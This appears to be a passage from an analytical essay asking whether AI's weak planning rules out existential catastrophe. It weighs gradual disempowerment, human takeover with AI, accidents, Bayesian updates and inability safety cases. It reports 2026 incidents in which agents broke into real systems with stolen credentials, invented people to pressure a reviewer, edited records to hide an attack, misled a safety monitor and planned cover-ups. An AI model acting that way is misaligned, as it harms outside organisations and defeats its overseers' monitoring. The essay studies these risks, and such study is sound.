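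AI could break this link by doing the work better or more cheaply. A company that kept people in charge of every decision would lose business to one that didn't. Workers and employers would also have less reason to invest in skills that AI seemed likely to replace, which would speed up the change. In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. If that is right, many people would do well until fairly late and see little reason to resist.

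Governments also need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the police and army, and even a dictator has to worry that soldiers will refuse an order. Governments that get most of their revenue from oil need their citizens less and can more easily ignore them. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar from a government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI companies, especially if AI also runs its security forces.

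They extend the argument to culture. An ideology that ruins the people who hold it has usually died out with them, but it could outlast them if AI systems wrote and spread most of what people read.

The milder outcome is relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but lose influence. Suppose people control 99% of an economy and AI systems control 1%. If the human part grows by 2% a year and the AI part by 10%, then after a century people are about seven times richer but control only 5% of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities. Even relative disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe if it were permanent.

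Paul Christiano told an influential earlier version of this story in *What failure looks like* (2019). Trial and error works best on goals that people can measure quickly, so AI will improve our ability to reach those goals faster than our ability to get what we really want. For example, a police force can measure reported crimes more easily than actual crimes. It might at first lower the number of reports by preventing crimes, but later do so by suppressing complaints and hiding its own failures. Christiano imagines the same thing happening in companies and legislatures, with no single moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People might notice early failures and fix them, but eventually the system would become too complicated for people to repair by unaided reasoning.

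Only the first half of Christiano's essay describes this route. In the second half, training produces AI systems that seek influence and behave well until they no longer need to. Those systems understand the world and adapt to what people do, so they need much of the ability the sceptic says is missing.

### How well would the AI have to plan?

Kulveit and colleagues say that humans can lose influence without "any deliberate or even agentic action by AIs", as people and institutions respond to their own incentives. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and lists the AI competence required as "variable".

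That may be true of the early stages. A company can replace translators or customer service staff with AI that plans badly. But the people who steer an economy are mostly managers, officials and military officers, and their jobs involve long tasks with many setbacks. When Kulveit and colleagues explain why companies would hand over such decisions, they assume that AI will eventually make better choices about investments and supply chains. An AI that could not plan would not offer that advantage, so weak planning would tend to leave people in the jobs where they have the most control.

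This protection is incomplete because institutions sometimes accept worse decisions that are cheaper and faster to make. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people already use AI to write and draw even where the best humans do it better. An official who approves whatever the software recommends has handed over the decision, even if the recommendation is poor.

### Could people take control back?

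The best objection to this route is that people would notice what was happening and stop it. They would have years to respond, and for much of that time they would still own the companies, vote and staff the armies. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, finds that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Mass unemployment or public anger might interrupt that progress.

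Kulveit and colleagues reply that a remedy in one area can leave people with less power in another. If AI takes most jobs, a government could tax the AI companies and pay everyone an income. But citizens would then depend on the government for their living, and it would no longer need their taxes. A country that held back on AI while others did not would also fall behind. These difficulties are real, but they do not show that a response would fail. Countries have sometimes accepted costs together, as when they phased out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

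Christiano gave another reason for pessimism on the podcast AXRP (2021). He said that once people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI workers, they have no other way to get it done, and the AI workers could also stop them from reversing the change.

Two obstacles could keep people from replacing AI systems they rely on. The first is dependence, which needs no planning by the AI. People could in principle relearn the work, but they might not manage it before the food ran out. The second is resistance by the AI systems, which would need strategy against opponents to defeat a determined human effort to replace them. The gradual route would then have become a takeover, and the sceptic's argument about weak planning would apply again.

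Resistance could also come from people. Owners who profit from automated companies might defend them with automated police, and the AI would only have to follow orders. The gradual route can therefore become permanent without AI that schemes, but only if people depend on AI very deeply or some group has the power to keep everyone else from changing course, and neither is inevitable.

### People supply the strategy

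In Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, an AI system with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible works out that it can use everything on Earth as raw material, including people. We can alter the example so that the system is superb at engineering and production but has no strategic sense and would never think of taking over. If a person who wants power makes the plans, guides the system whenever a step calls for judgment, hides what it is doing and decides when to expand, everyone else still loses control of the future.

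Stuxnet, the malicious software that the United States used to sabotage Iranian nuclear centrifuges, is a small-scale example of the same division of labor. People spent years gathering intelligence and planning the attack, and the software carried out its part without any representation of the attack's purpose. Future AI could do far more kinds of work. An intelligence agency might use one system to break into foreign networks, spread false information and make other organizations dependent on the system, while the agency's officers decided when to act and when to stay hidden.

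One objection is that this only moves the planning from the AI to the person. That is a fair defense of Carlsmith's account of the danger, since the person and the AI together meet his three conditions. It doesn't save the argument from weak planning, because the evidence for that argument concerns only what the AI contributes.

Who does the planning also affects how to prevent a catastrophe. Police, courts and limits on access can stop human planners, and conspirators have to communicate, which leaves traces. One person can also direct only so many AI systems at once. But a catastrophe planned by people requires less of the AI than an AI takeover does, so it may become possible sooner.

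Another objection is that people have always been able to misuse powerful technology. But unlike a nuclear weapon, one AI system can help with many kinds of harm, and copying it costs almost nothing once someone has the model. These differences matter most for models that anyone can download, because a developer that runs a model only on its own computers can refuse dangerous requests or close an account.

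Making AI more obedient would not stop a would-be ruler from using it to seize power, and might make that easier. A system that faithfully does what its user wants would help with the plan unless its developers had also trained it to refuse.

### Would human rule with AI be permanent?

Permanence is the hardest part of this route to establish. Tyrants have seized countries many times, but they die, quarrel with their allies and lose wars. To be an existential catastrophe, a human takeover would have to cover all or nearly all of the world and outlast the people who began it.

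Weak planning by AI makes a human takeover harder, because a ruler whose AI cannot manage a long operation still needs officials and officers, any of whom might refuse, leak the plan or start a coup of their own. AI that carries out long tasks reliably would weaken this check. Suppose a plot needs 50 people who each have a 5% chance of betraying it. If their decisions are independent, the plot has only about an 8% chance of staying secret. If AI does most of the work and only five people have to know, the chance rises to about 77%. Better planning by AI could therefore make a human takeover much more likely to succeed, even if the AI never wanted power or devised any strategy.

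Destruction avoids this problem, since Noah Smith's terrorist with an engineered virus would not have to govern anyone afterwards. But even a terrible attack would be existential only if it reached isolated communities as well as cities, or did so much damage that the survivors never recovered. That would be hard to do, but it depends on the weapon and its makers, and puzzle scores are weak evidence of whether they could succeed.

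### Damage from ordinary tasks

An agent can also do harm by pursuing its task too hard. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model had to find hidden information on a fictional target. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

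In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database.

Anthropic found two faults: a reckless willingness to continue the task even when this could cause harm, and biased reasoning, in which a model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite clear signs that it was not. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with stronger signs that the internet was real, the model was more likely to mention possible harm, but it acted much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

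The models broke into real systems without needing a plan to take power. Anthropic found no sign that they had tried to conceal their actions, coordinate with other agents or pursue any goal beyond the task.

However, the AI in these incidents could plan. The runs took about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Mythos 5 needed an account to publish its package, and it needed an email address to get the account. It first tried to find money for a phone number so that it could register an email address. When that failed, it found a free email service that worked. Long tasks require this kind of planning, in which a model pursues a series of subgoals and changes its approach when one fails. A weaker planner would probably have given up earlier and done less damage.

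The same faults could matter in systems meant to catch misbehavior. Anthropic tested one of its monitoring systems, itself a language model, on the record of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions when it could not read Mythos 5's reasoning, but only about 1% when it could, because the false claim that everything was a simulation misled the monitor too. Mythos 5 got past a safeguard, at least in this later test, without any apparent plan to do so.

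### When the task leads to deception

Anthropic's finding of no concealment applies to those four incidents. The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a more troubling result from a separate test in July 2026, in which agents took unauthorized action against real people or organizations in 10 of 122 runs. Most of these actions came from Mythos 5.

In one run, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the reviewer who had to approve the change, and when someone challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also left messages offering to collaborate with other agents, and some later agents used what it had left behind. The reviewer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

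Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI concluded that the deception was a by-product of pursuing the task. Some of the instructions wrongly suggested that the task had no legitimate solution, which may have encouraged the agent to look for illegitimate ones, but it sometimes behaved this way even with correct instructions.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results, so the behavior is unlikely to be unique to one model, although a simulation cannot measure how often it would happen in ordinary use.

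According to Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, about 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, an AI company, and planned a cover-up on message boards they had built for themselves. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

Cotra is right to take the agents' coordination seriously, because it is evidence against the view that agents can only follow a fixed list of steps. But the agents left tens of thousands of messages describing what they had done, and they did not have to hold on to power against people who knew about them. So even if they are halfway to the behavior needed for a takeover, they may be much less than halfway to succeeding at one.

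### Could an accident be existential?

The incidents of 2026 were far from existential, although they harmed some organizations and could have harmed more. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes further cases, such as a model that submitted a sensitive form on a real website. The company judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

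The main objection to this route is that people can recover from an accident by disconnecting the agent, restoring the data and correcting the mistake. An agent that is merely reckless may resist a particular obstacle, but it has no reason to prevent recovery once its task is over. Even a larger accident that killed many people might leave the survivors in control.

Recovery would be harder if people had already handed over essential services to AI. Suppose a country has 20 such services and each has a 5% chance of failing in a crisis. The chance that all 20 fail together is about one in 10²⁶ if the failures are independent, but 5% if every service runs on the same model and a single flaw causes all the failures. Christiano warns that people could reach a point where they could not recover from such a failure. But he says it differs from an ordinary accident mainly because powerful influence-seeking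 systems remain afterwards. Without such systems, recovery depends on whether enough people still know how to produce food, electricity and medicine.

Poor planning can also cause accidents, as when an agent moving a database deletes the backup too early. Better planning would prevent many such mistakes, but it would also give reckless agents more ways around a barrier. Weak planning is therefore less reassuring about accidents than about takeover, though the accidents it causes are unlikely to be existential unless people have let agents control things whose loss would be catastrophic.

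### Does the reply change the subject?

Answering the sceptic with these routes partly changes the subject. A sceptic who says "language models plan too badly to take over" can accept everything Kulveit and colleagues say, since a gradual loss of human influence is not a takeover by AI. For the same reason, the sceptic can accept that a human could use obedient AI to become a dictator. If someone who has warned for years about scheming AI answers the planning objection by talking about unemployment, the sceptic may fairly ask whether they still believe the original warning.

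A critic can grant that a takeover is impossible and still reject the sceptic's fifth premise, but must then show that at least one other route could be existential, not just harmful. Gradual disempowerment and rule by humans using AI are the most plausible candidates, since each could in principle be permanent. The incidents of 2026 do not by themselves show that either could be existential.

Planning still matters to these routes. AI that replaces managers, runs a police state or spends a day breaking into a company has to be good at long tasks, but it often doesn't need its own strategy for defeating people.

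| Route | Ability at long tasks | Strategy against opponents | Could it be existential? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over | High | The AI needs it | Yes, by definition |
| People gradually hand over control | Low for many jobs, high for management and government | The AI needs it only if it has to resist people | Yes, if people cannot reverse it |
| A person or group rules with AI's help | Higher the fewer people take part | People can supply it | Yes, if the rule is worldwide and lasting |
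| People use AI to make a weapon of mass destruction | Low if people organize the project | People can supply it | Only if humanity dies out or never recovers |
| An agent does damage during a task | Low for simple mistakes, high for the worst incidents of 2026 | Not needed, though some agents deceived people | Very unlikely, unless people depend on AI for essential services |

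## How much should evidence about planning change an estimate of the risk?

In the modest version of the sceptic's argument, planning failures lower our estimate of the probability of catastrophe without ruling it out. How much they should lower it depends on how surprising the failures were. If early models would probably have failed whether or not later ones were going to succeed, we learn little from their failure.

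### The likelihood ratio

Suppose H is a hypothesis and E is a piece of evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing E if H is true, divided by the probability of seeing E if H is false. Bayes' theorem then gives

odds of H after seeing E = odds of H before × P(E | H) / P(E | not H).

The odds of H are the probability that H is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 50% means odds of 1. A likelihood ratio of 1 does not change the odds.

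To illustrate with invented numbers, let H be the claim that language models will never plan well enough for a takeover, and start by giving it a 50% probability. If H is true, early models had a 0.95 chance of failing planning tests. If H is false, they still had a 0.80 chance, since early versions of a technology usually work badly. The ratio is 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.19, so the failures raise the probability of H from 50% to about 54%.

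Later models do well on the same kind of test. Suppose this had a probability of 0.10 if H is true and 0.60 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 1/6, so the odds of H fall from 1.19 to 0.20 and its probability to about 17%. The successes change the estimate far more than the failures did because people on both sides had good reason to expect the failures.

The probability of H before a test must equal the average of its probabilities after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. In the example, early models had an 87.5% chance of failing overall. Failure raises the probability of H to 54.3%, and success would have lowered it to 20%. The weighted average is 0.875 × 54.3% + 0.125 × 20% = 50%, which is the probability before the test. So if success would have left a sceptic's view unchanged, failure could not have strengthened it.

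### What a sceptic could dispute

A sceptic can accept the method and reject the numbers. Each row below the first changes one assumption.

| Assumption | H after early failures | H after later successes |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 54% | 17% |
| H starts at 90% | 91% | 64% |
| Early failure had a probability of only 0.30 if H is false | 76% | 35% |
| Later success had a probability of 0.50 if H is true | 54% | 50% |

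A sceptic who starts at 90% needs a reason that doesn't come from the tests. The usual theoretical reasons, compounding errors and fixed computation per token, apply mainly to models that don't reason in writing. A sceptic who claims that early failure was surprising must also have expected early models to plan quite well if H was false.

The last row is the sceptic's best option, because the puzzles have fixed rules and no opponents, so a model might master them and still never outwit a government. But if passing the test is such weak evidence, failing it is fairly weak evidence too. If the chances of success are 0.50 and 0.60, the chances of failure are 0.50 and 0.40, and a failure would move even odds only to 56% in the sceptic's favour.

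Both sides can also count the same evidence several times. If someone treated failures in eight puzzle domains as independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.19, the probability of H would rise from 50% to 80%. But one model's failures in eight domains probably share a cause, as do its successes, so eight of either are much weaker evidence than eight independent results.

### El Louadi's missing evidence

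El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, applies this kind of reasoning to the whole case for existential risk. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines. El Louadi says that sixty years later nobody has observed sustained self-improvement, autonomous strategic awareness, or misalignment that is both lethal and intractable. He argues that such a long absence "demands a Bayesian update toward skepticism" about near-term existential catastrophe, in response to the objection that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence.

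He is right that missing evidence can count, but the size of the update depends on likelihoods, which he doesn't give. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 8%, and that these phenomena would certainly not have appeared by now if no catastrophe lay ahead. Their absence lowers the 8% to 7.6% if they had a 5% chance of appearing by now given a coming catastrophe, and to 4.2% if they had a 50% chance.

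Most of the sixty years without self-improving computers should change the risk estimate only slightly, since people who fear superintelligence did not expect the computers of 1985 to redesign themselves. The absence of lethal misalignment is even weaker evidence, because nobody would be here to record it if it had killed everyone.

El Louadi's more recent evidence is that annual research spending grew from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But MMLU scores can't exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as models approach that limit. METR's time horizons have no upper limit, and their growth has sped up.

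In 2026 agents deceived a software reviewer and coordinated an attack on a real company. These are at least partial examples of the autonomous strategy he found missing, so by his own rule they should make him somewhat less sceptical.

### From planning to the total risk

The probability that models will plan well differs from the probability of catastrophe, because some routes to catastrophe don't require the AI to plan, such as people using AI to carry out their own plans. Suppose someone puts the total risk at 8%, with six percentage points from routes that require the AI to plan and two from routes that don't. Evidence that halves the six points would lower the total to 5%, and proof that AI could never plan would lower it to 2%.

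To combine the two illustrations, suppose the six points are based on even odds that language models will plan well enough, and that no other kind of AI could do the planning. The early failures then lower the total from 8% to about 7.5%, and the later successes raise it to about 12%. Someone who lowered their estimate by half a point because of GPT-4's failures should since have raised it by about four and a half points.

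This treats the other two points as fixed, which is probably too simple, because AI that is better at long tasks would also let a would-be dictator manage with fewer accomplices. Some estimates have no such remainder. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds the probabilities of two paths to extinction or permanent disempowerment, but both require an AI takeover, so halving the chance of takeover halves the total.

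People's starting estimates differ by much more than these changes. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that 1,321 AI researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. Kauk put the same question to 241 language models, whose median answer was 10%. He thinks they were probably echoing published surveys and other training data, so their agreement is not an independent check.

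### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith estimated the risk by multiplying the probabilities he gave his six premises, where each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true. He published these numbers in April 2021.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Does evidence about planning affect it? |
|---|---|---|
| People can build systems that meet his three conditions | 65% | Yes, since agentic planning is one of the conditions |
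| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | Somewhat, since the incentive depends partly on how useful planning is |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | Hardly |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Somewhat, since poor planners would do less damage |
| Their power-seeking disempowers nearly all of humanity for good | 40% | Yes, especially evidence about strategy against opponents |
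| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | No |

The product is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

With the 2021 numbers, evidence that halved the probability of the first premise would lower the total risk to 2.6%, while evidence that made the premise certain would raise the total only to 7.9%, because Carlsmith already thought such systems were more likely than not. He was forecasting almost fifty years ahead, so GPT-4's failures in 2023 would have given him little reason to change his mind.

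The online tool described in *We made a map of the doom debate* calculates how quickly a user's total changes with each probability they enter. With Carlsmith's numbers, raising the probability of the first premise by ten percentage points would add about 0.8 points to the total, while raising the fifth by ten would add about 1.3. The fifth premise depends heavily on strategy against opponents, and there is much less evidence about that than about puzzles.

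Carlsmith warns readers not to rely on the exact figure. His central estimate varied between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and combining his low or high guesses for every premise gave a range of about 1% to 40%. He also calls the figure a lower bound, and would add one or two percentage points for power-seeking that doesn't fit his premises. The figure excludes catastrophes in which AI gives power to the wrong people, so it corresponds to the six points in the illustration rather than the eight.

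### Four ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne 2026, in *Philosophy of AI*) gives an argument for existential risk with only two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. The paper then describes two ways each premise could be false. AI might never become extremely powerful, because the science is too hard (a "technical plateau") or because humanity bans the research. Or it might become extremely powerful without destroying humanity, because its goals don't lead it to do so or because people can detect and disable the systems whose goals do.

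Humanity is destroyed only if all four protections fail, so Cappelen and colleagues multiply the chances of failure. If each protection has a 50% chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. At 10% each, the risk is about 66%, and at 90% each, it is 0.01%. Cappelen and colleagues consider 90% too optimistic and conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%".

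Doubts about planning support the case for a technical plateau. Cappelen and colleagues cite Marcus as a prominent defender of the view that making language models larger won't produce planning. They reply that such obstacles may matter more over the next few decades than over the few thousand years their estimate covers. That is a fair answer to their question, but a delay of several decades would matter a great deal to anyone deciding what to do now.

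They also define the plateau strictly, as AI never becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity, even in the hands of terrorists. Weak planning does not guarantee that. If it did, and the other three protections stayed at 50%, a sceptic who raised the plateau's chance from 50% to 80% would cut the estimated risk from 6.25% to 2.5%. Someone who lowered that chance to 10% after seeing recent planning scores would raise the estimate to 11.25%.

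In a reply, *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, the philosopher Leonard Dung points out that this method will overestimate the risk if it misses a way to survive, such as the possibility that many powerful AI systems might keep one another in check, while Carlsmith's method will underestimate the risk if it misses a way to be destroyed. Dung therefore treats the first method's estimate as an upper bound and Carlsmith's as a lower bound, and recommends using both. A sceptic about planning can use both by lowering the probability of Carlsmith's first premise and raising the probability of a plateau. If the lower bound is then higher than the upper bound, at least one of the estimates is wrong.

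### Inability arguments in safety cases

AI developers use safety cases, which are related to the argument from weak planning but more careful. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The practice comes from industries such as aerospace and nuclear power, and Feakins (2026) notes in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that it now appears in the safety policies of leading AI developers.

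Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, set out several kinds of argument that a safety case could use. The simplest is inability: the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without supervision and with plenty of computing power. The argument goes as follows:

1. A red team, whose job is to think like an attacker, lists ways in which the system or its users could cause a catastrophe.
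2. The team designs proxy tasks, chosen so that a system that cannot do them could not carry out those strategies either.
3. Developers train the system specifically on the proxy tasks, and it still fails.
4. They argue that this training would have brought out the ability if the system had it, that the system will not gain the ability while in use, and that the red team is about as good at finding strategies as real attackers or the system itself.

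The argument from weak planning uses Blocksworld as a proxy for the planning an AI would need to gain power, but this proxy is mostly unvalidated. Nobody has shown that every route to power requires the skills Blocksworld tests, and GPT-4's best-known Blocksworld scores came from a model with no tools and no special training on the puzzles.

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) describes a version that relies more directly on planning, in which a developer could argue that a model cannot manipulate people because it lacks strategic planning, awareness of its own situation, or an understanding of what others think. This indirect approach is attractive because a realistic direct test of manipulation needs human participants.

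Google DeepMind published an inability case for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the company argued that a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and situational awareness to cause severe harm. It used proxy tasks to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of them. The outside reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on the model's release or meant it only as research.

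The reviewers objected that severe harm, which they took to begin at $1 billion in losses, doesn't always require stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which involved no concealment, crashed 8.5 million computers and caused estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. This is a good objection to a claim about severe harm, but it has less force against a claim about permanent takeover, because people noticed the faulty update and recovered from it.

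It is also hard to show statistically that a model can't do something. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, observe that current tests readily show what a model can do but rarely give rigorous evidence of what it can't. If a model succeeds at a task with probability p, the chance that it fails n independent attempts in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a 1% success rate with 95% confidence, testers need about 300 failures in a row. To rule out 0.1%, they need about 3,000. Even then, the result covers only that task under those conditions, and a user may later find a better prompt or add a tool. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) similarly concludes that tests can establish lower bounds on a model's abilities but not upper bounds.

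### Why inability arguments expire

An inability argument relies on models lacking certain abilities, many of which developers are trying to build. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case make this point about situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth, which also make a product more useful. It applies at least as well to planning, since customers want agents that can finish long jobs. The reviewers recommend that a safety case specify what behaviour would invalidate it.

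A safety case based on ordinary Blocksworld problems would have lasted about 18 months, from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to o1-preview's near-perfect score in September 2024. Measures without a ceiling give more warning. If a developer considered a model dangerous once its time horizon reached eight times the current best, and horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, new models would reach that level in three doublings, or about 11 months. The UK AISI accepts inability as a good safety argument for systems with low enough capabilities, but says confidence in that argument should fall as test results approach the danger threshold.

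Tests can stop being useful before anyone agrees that a model is dangerous. The blog post *Smokey this is not nam or already over the red line* quotes Anthropic as reporting that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of the company's automated tests for AI research ability. Anthropic therefore relied largely on asking 16 people whether the model could probably replace an entry-level worker at the company within three months. Eleven said no and five said yes or probably.

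Anthropic then questioned the five again and found that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. The post objects that nobody questioned the other eleven again. This is fair, because rechecking just the answers that suggest danger can only make the model look safer.

By August 2026, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which adapts DeepMind's safety case, found a "strong case" for dropping the inability argument altogether.
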